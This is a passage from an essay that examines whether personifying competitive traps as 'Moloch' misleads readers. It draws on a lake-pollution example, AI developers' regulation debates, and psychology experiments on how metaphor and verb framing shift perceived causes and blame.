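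By the end of November the two companies were offering different solutions. Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate protections before crossing each one, so that a cautious company wouldn't be at a disadvantage. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and decided to publish OpenAI's figures even though competitors could learn from them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they didn't say who would check that companies respected the thresholds, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without enforcement, Mike could sign such a pact and then ignore it. Amodei wanted legislation that would let public authorities stop a company from training or releasing a model.

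### Who writes the rules

None of the thousand owners can set the county's fines, whereas AI developers actively take part in debates about the laws that govern them. A 2025 attempt in the United States sought to prevent states from regulating AI, without any federal law to replace their rules. Amodei opposed it publicly, including in a New York Times article that June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that campaign and argues that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the regulations.

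In this case a developer argued for rules that would bind it as well as its rivals. Someone who sincerely believed that competition was forcing him to take risks would do this, and Rosa would pass the same test by supporting a ban on dumping. Supporting such rules doesn't prove sincerity, because a company may also gain from strict rules that its rivals find harder to meet.

Amodei proposed letting the federal government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, objects that only rich companies such as Anthropic could pay for the testing, and that limits on open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, would push smaller firms out of the market. Amodei's November principles would apply only to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, which exempts most small firms but would still burden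 a newcomer trying to catch up. Readers can take that burden seriously without judging Amodei's motives, because the law would have the same effect regardless.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and he thinks regulation could change what is profitable. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," he writes. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, with two profitable quarters in a row and a share sale on the way, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. By his description, Anthropic was closer to Steve's position than to the last owner's, since a company in the lead can slow down a little and still be ahead.

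Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", but he thinks a successful company can start a "race to the top" in which others copy its safety practices. He sees a tension in leading, because the leader has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, or that circumstances leave it no choice. He also observes that a company in second place could still set a good example. If so, Anthropic doesn't have to stay ahead of the others to influence them.

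Amodei's account of the risks gives Moloch only a small role. The risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", he writes, and on the societies that govern it. His company chose to drop its promise to pause and later chose to delay a model. Altman's company chose to release Astra and twice chose to pause training. Both companies were also under real pressure, since each had reason to think a long halt by one company would mainly help the others.

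In McKeown's terms, the race is at least avoidable, because legislators could require every developer in their country to wait, or permit the developers to agree to wait. A critic would need evidence that particular people were keeping the race going because they gained from it to call it deliberate. Profits alone aren't enough, since Steve's neighbours also made money for a while from a collapse that none of them wanted. Private lobbying against a rule that an executive supported in public would be much stronger evidence.

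## Judging what the personification does to readers

A writer who knows who had a choice at the lake may still prefer to say that Moloch polluted it. People who like the name say that it makes traps easier to notice, moves readers to act and keeps them from hating individuals. Critics say that it misleads readers about causes, remedies and blame. Both sides are making claims about how the name affects readers. Psychologists have tested similar wording in experiments, but the descriptions were of share prices and burning napkins rather than gods.

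### What a face is supposed to add

One introduction to Moloch for newcomers begins at an airport baggage claim. A few passengers crowd the conveyor belt to see their bags sooner, blocking everyone else's view. The people behind them push forward too, and everyone waits longer. Where passengers behave better, they stand behind a yellow line and step forward only when they see their own bags. The writer argues that people often have a vague feeling that a system leads to failure as if by design, and that giving the problem a name and a face helps them examine it and find a way out.

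This is plausible, because people who have a word for a pattern can look for other cases, but they may also see the pattern where it doesn't exist. Another of the writer's examples is a cheap laptop accessory from a company that uses child labour. The shopper gets a bargain and the company makes a sale, while an eight-year-old is harmed. That is a serious wrong, but as described it isn't a multipolar trap, because the company and the shopper both benefit. A useful name should help people find more traps and tell them from other kinds of harm, and it isn't obvious that personification helps with the second task.

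The blogger kylescot, in *But actually, egregores*, argues from his own experience that picturing a monster can motivate people. (An egregore, in occult writing, is a spirit that a group creates through its shared thoughts.) He already had some grasp of why platforms compete to make their videos more addictive, but he didn't change his habits much until he pictured the process as a "Big Bad" that might get him. After that, he took his social media use more seriously and thought harder about other processes that might be working against him.

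This is one person's report, and he might have changed his habits for other reasons, such as thinking about the problem more often. He was also dealing with something he could change by himself. Even if every owner at the lake were terrified of Moloch, each would still gain $299 a month by disconnecting his filter. Fear would help them only if it led them to ask the county for a fine.

kylescot also thinks it is a mistake to blame TikTok's executives, who are part of a wider system of incentives. When he deals with a health insurance company, he imagines that he is fighting a beast, which lets him feel love and forgiveness for the employees trapped in it with him. That is a real benefit to a clerk who has no power over the company's rules. An executive who wrote the rules would get the same forgiveness, though, because the picture of the beast doesn't distinguish between them. He admits that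 the idea is an "obviously abusable instance of agent detection", meaning the human habit of seeing a mind behind events.

### A dispute among Alexander's readers

Some of Alexander's readers argued about these benefits in an online discussion of myth. One was willing to bet that *Meditations on Moloch* was among their community's five most effective essays at getting people to pursue good in the world, and credited its use of myth. In a comment on the same side, a reader argued that sound arguments alone seldom change what people do, except for the few who are best at taking ideas seriously.

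A critic replied that the essay had unintentionally promoted ignorance by leaving readers unaware that economists had long studied these problems and had good tools for them. He said that because theory is dry, people skip it if a story gives them an illusion of understanding, and that he had met many readers of the essay who had skipped it. He also objected that a writer who is wrong can use a myth just as effectively.

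The lake example shows what such readers would miss. Of the $1,000 of damage that Steve's waste does each month, $999 falls on other owners. Economists call this an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people other than the one who makes it, and they have several remedies for it:

- The county could charge Steve for the damage he does to others. This is a Pigovian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou.
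- The other owners could pay Steve to filter, in what economists call a Coasian bargain, after Ronald Coase. If each of the 999 paid 30 cents, Steve would receive $299.70, slightly more than he loses by filtering, and each of them would save $1. The difficulty is that each would rather let the others pay.
- Somebody could own the lake and rent it to the farms. He could charge each farm up to $700 a month if they all filtered and nothing if they all polluted, so he would insist on filters.

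The critic complained that Alexander uses the fish farm story to argue against libertarianism, while economists use the same story to argue for privatizing fisheries.

Someone who knew only that Moloch had fouled the lake probably wouldn't think of any of these remedies. But the critic's evidence that the essay keeps people from learning them is the readers he has met, and his opponent offered only a bet. They could both be right, since an essay can move more people to act while leaving them with a poor idea of what to do. Measuring how much the personification contributes to either effect would require comparing the essay's effects on readers with those of a version without Moloch.

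The name may have misled one commenter in the discussion. He argued that competition had given people their values, because parents who loved their children left more descendants. People therefore sacrifice only what Moloch has given them, he said, and Moloch is impossible to defeat "by definition". Others answered that someone can be glad that evolution produced his values and still want to protect them now. The commenter had treated the selection that shaped parental love and the rivalry between present-day competitors as a single benefactor, which is easier when both are called Moloch. He might have made the same mistake with the word "competition", but he would have found it harder to say that competition had given people something and was entitled to take it back.

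### Enemies and remedies

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), George Lakoff and Mark Johnson discuss a more familiar personification. People say that inflation has attacked the economy, robbed them of their savings or outwitted the best economists. Lakoff and Johnson point out that such language makes inflation an adversary as well as a person. They argue that the metaphor helps to justify government actions such as declaring war on inflation, setting targets and calling for sacrifices.

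In a war, people expect to make sacrifices. A nurse whose government asks her to accept a smaller pay rise to help defeat inflation may not ask why she, rather than a landlord, should bear the cost. Moloch is an adversary too, and readers who picture one may look for a way to defeat it before they ask who is paying for the filters. But Lakoff and Johnson were analysing how people talk. A government that wanted to hold down wages might have done so without the metaphor, so experiments are better evidence of whether it changes anyone's mind.

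In experiments reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked participants to read about rising crime in an imaginary city and suggest what to do about it. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and others that it was a virus infecting the city. Those who read about a beast were more likely to suggest catching and punishing criminals, while those who read about a virus were more likely to suggest social reforms.

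Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014, adding versions that contained no metaphor, and found that the metaphors made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first study, so researchers needed to recheck which answers suited which metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky did so and again found an effect. The effect may well be real, but it seems to depend on the exact materials and on what people already think.

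If the effect found in the crime experiments carries over to Moloch, readers who picture a monster might prefer a grand plan to defeat it to a $300 fine. The experiments are some reason to suspect this, but not strong evidence for it, because nobody in them had to choose between a large remedy and a small one. People also have strong opinions about crime, and have probably never thought about fish farm filters.

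### Share prices that climb

Stock market reports personify prices so routinely that readers hardly notice. Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006), in *Metaphors and the market*, compared agent metaphors, such as "the Nasdaq climbed higher", with object metaphors, such as "the Nasdaq was pushed higher". They suspected that agent metaphors would lead people to expect a trend to continue, because someone who is climbing presumably wants to reach the top. That expectation would be a mistake, since economists generally hold that one day's price movement doesn't predict the next day's.

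Students at Cornell University looked at six days of prices for the Nasdaq share index, some rising and some falling. Each student saw the prices either as a graph or as a table of numbers, with comments that used agent metaphors, object metaphors or no metaphors. The students rated where the commentator expected the index to close the next day, and where they themselves expected it to close, on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher). The table gives the average rating after rising days minus the average after falling days. A larger number means the students more strongly expected a trend to continue.

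| Wording | Commentator's supposed view, graph | Commentator's supposed view, numbers | Student's own forecast, graph | Student's own forecast, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphor | 2.51 | 1.58 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Object metaphor | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No metaphor | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

The agent metaphors affected what students thought the commentator believed more than they affected the students' own forecasts. Wording accounted for about 13% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the beliefs students attributed to the commentator, and 4% in their own forecasts. When Morris and colleagues adjusted for those attributed beliefs, wording no longer had a significant effect on the forecasts.

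So the students may have taken "climbed" as a hint from someone who knew more than they did, which would be reasonable. Morris and colleagues reject this explanation because such a hint should work equally well beside a graph and beside a table, and the metaphors worked better beside a graph. But for the students' own forecasts, that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The paper also reports 64 students, while its statistical tests imply about 108.

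The experiment is relevant to the complaint that calling a process Moloch implies it has a goal when it has none. Someone who reads that Moloch is polluting the lake may expect the pollution to continue. That expectation would be wrong only after the county introduced the fine, and a share index has no equivalent of that change.

Readers also know that Moloch is a figure of speech, whereas most people don't notice that a "climbing" index is one. Morris and colleagues cite research in which people who became aware of a metaphor could suppress its literal meaning. This supports Alexander's defence that nobody believes in the demon. But Prast, Sanders and Leonhard (2018), in *Can Words Breed or Kill Investment?*, point out that linguists disagree about familiar metaphors. Some think a metaphor loses its force once people use it without noticing, while others think it is most powerful then. If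 the second view is right, Moloch may be less misleading for newcomers, who find the name strange, than for people who use it every week.

Morris and colleagues also collected 1,454 descriptions of share indexes from a business programme on American television in the first half of 2000. Commentators used more agent metaphors when an index had risen, especially if it had risen steadily. The shape of the line was enough to suggest an agent, though presumably none of them believed the index had intentions. A person who senses Moloch behind a steady trend may likewise be responding to its steadiness, without knowing any more about its cause.

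### Who ignited the napkin

The complaint that Moloch hides people's choices is better supported. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, asked 236 Stanford students to read about a Mrs Smith who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. In one version "she had ignited the napkin", and in the other "the napkin had ignited". Both versions describe the same people and events, and differ only in whether Mrs Smith is the subject of a few verbs.

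Students who read that she ignited the napkin gave her an average blame rating of 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 in the other group. They also thought she should pay more of the $1,500 damage, $935 on average compared with $689. Both differences were about half a standard deviation, which psychologists consider a medium-sized effect.

In a second experiment, 179 students also learned how much an independent panel had blamed her. The wording still changed what they thought she should pay by $153, but the panel's opinion mattered much more. Students asked for an average of $426 when the panel blamed her a little and $974 when it blamed her a lot.

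A third experiment tested whether the wording mattered for an event people knew about and could watch. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast on live television. Fausey and Boroditsky had 589 people read either that he "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore", and also showed many of them the video. The participants divided the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Those who read that he tore the bodice gave him 39% of the blame and chance 34%, while those who read that it tore gave him 30% and chance 43%. Seeing the video didn't remove the effect.

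Other researchers have since checked these results. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the restaurant experiments, confirming the original findings in English but getting mixed results in Croatian. Posavec's master's thesis at the University of Zagreb, *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (2023), tried thirteen different accidents in Croatian. A conference poster by Sudo, Durant and colleagues, *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus ‘the Napkin Ignited'* (2019), reported an effect among American undergraduates.

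| Experiment | Did naming the person as subject increase blame? | Did it increase the payment or punishment? |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant fire, 236 students, English | Yes | Yes |
| Restaurant fire with a panel's verdict, 179 students, English | Not asked | Yes |
| Super Bowl, 589 people online, English | Yes, for Timberlake | Yes, for Timberlake |
| Restaurant fire, 2022 replication, English | Yes | Yes |
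| Restaurant fire, 2022 replication, Croatian | Yes, but less | No |
| Thirteen accidents, 462 people, Croatian | In four of the thirteen | In none |
| Accident, 2019 poster, English | Yes | Yes |

The effect seems fairly well supported for the restaurant fire in English. It may not hold for every story, because the results differed for the thirteen Croatian accidents, although that difference could also come from the language.

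Like "the napkin had ignited", "Moloch fouled the lake" leaves out the people responsible. Readers might therefore blame the owners less, as the participants blamed Timberlake less, and might assign to Moloch the share of blame that the participants gave to chance. But "the lake became polluted" also leaves out the owners, so the experiments give writers a reason to name the people responsible whether or not they mention Moloch.

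These studies also all concern a single person and an accident. At the lake, a thousand people acted deliberately, and a reader who knows that may be harder to sway. A speaker's choice of words can also result from his own judgement, as well as influence someone else's. According to *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people who thought an outcome was intentional were more likely to describe it with someone as the subject of the verb. Someone who says Moloch did it may have already decided that nobody was to blame.

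Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied a case closer to Moloch in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), because an AI system could be treated as an agent alongside the people involved. They asked people to divide credit and responsibility for a picture made with AI. Describing the system as an agent rather than a tool changed how human-like it seemed to readers and how they divided credit among the people. This fits the critic's worry that adding a non-human agent alters what readers think of the humans. Still, the AI system exists and helped produce the picture, so a reader could sincerely give it some of the credit, but could not sincerely fine Moloch.

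### Explaining and excusing

Some people worry that explaining wrongdoing by circumstances will lead readers to excuse it, whether or not the explanation personifies those circumstances as a god. The psychologists Arthur Miller, Amy Buddie and Anne Gordon tested this in 1999. According to the summary of their research in *Excuse and justification* (Pleasants 2021), people who had to produce their own explanation of a harmful act before judging it were more lenient than people who judged it first and explained it afterwards.

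By contrast, participants who read that a person's situation explained his bad behaviour thought the researcher was excusing him, but didn't become more lenient themselves. Pleasants calls the evidence "suggestive but limited". He notes that participants had only minutes to take in an unfamiliar theory, and says that some students on his Holocaust course become more inclined to excuse perpetrators as they learn about social explanations.

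*Account-giving for a corporate transgression influences moral judgment* reports a similar effect for a company's wrongdoing. Among 324 students, those who had to explain the company's use of child labour condemned it less than those who only read about it.

If these results carry over, people who write about Moloch are most at risk of excusing too much, because they construct the explanations. A reader who sees the name once in an article may just conclude that the writer is excusing someone. The risk would be greater for a reader who starts using the name to explain new cases, as the introduction for newcomers encourages people to do.

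Leniency is sometimes justified. Pleasants distinguishes whether an explanation causes people to excuse someone from whether it gives them a good reason to. The losses facing the last owner to disconnect his filter are a good reason to blame him less, but they don't excuse Steve. A critic therefore needs to show that talk of Moloch makes people lenient towards the wrong owners, and none of these experiments measured that.

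### An experiment on the name itself

None of the experiments used a god's name that readers knew to be a figure of speech. The fish farm story would suit an experiment that did, because correct answers can be worked out from its numbers. Everyone would read about the lake, but one version would call what happened "Moloch", another would call it "a multipolar trap", and a third would not name it. Half the readers of each version would also get the numbers for the filters and the waste.

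The readers would then predict what a $300 fine would do, say how confident they were, and divide the blame between Steve, the last owner to disconnect, the county and nobody in particular. They would also sort some new cases, including the laptop accessory, into traps and other harms. A month later, the experimenter could ask whether they had done anything about a similar problem where they lived.

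Comparing "Moloch" with "a multipolar trap" would separate the effect of personification from the effect of having a name. If readers who saw "Moloch" were more confident but worse at predicting the effect of the fine, the critic would be right about the illusion of understanding. If they predicted it just as well and were more likely to have acted a month later, his opponent would have good evidence that myth helps. If the harm appeared only among readers who didn't get the figures, writers could keep the name and add the figures.

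To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one in the restaurant story, the experiment would need about 64 people in each group. Detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, which seems more realistic for an obvious figure of speech, would take about 390 in each group, or more than 2,300 in all six. Regular users of the name would also be worth testing separately from people who had never seen it.

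### When to use the name

Until someone runs such an experiment, a cautious writer can keep most of the claimed benefits of the name "Moloch" and avoid most of the likely harm. The name is harmless when readers have an explanation in front of them that is complete without it. It works better as a rallying cry than as a cause, as Ngo's dialogue concluded, so it suits a speech to people who already know how the trap works. It is a poor choice in an inquiry into who was responsible or in a proposal for a remedy.

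The post on myth that started the discussion among Alexander's readers similarly advises people to mark clearly when they start and stop speaking in myths, but one commenter thought its writer hadn't kept mythical and literal speech apart very well himself. It is probably safest to explain the competition first and mention Moloch afterwards, as Alexander does with Las Vegas.

A writer who uses the name Moloch should also say who is competing and for what, what keeps each of them from stopping, and who could change that. One sentence is enough for the lake example: "Moloch fouled the lake, because each of a thousand owners gains $299 a month by disconnecting his filter and the county has not imposed a fine." The owners and the county are now the subjects of verbs, as Mrs Smith was in the version that made readers hold her more responsible, and readers can see that they could ask the county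 to impose a fine.

Titles and slogans need more care, because people repeat them without the text that explains them. "Moloch's Bargain" is harmless as the title of a paper that reports its measurements, but someone who repeats the title elsewhere should also give the paper's findings.
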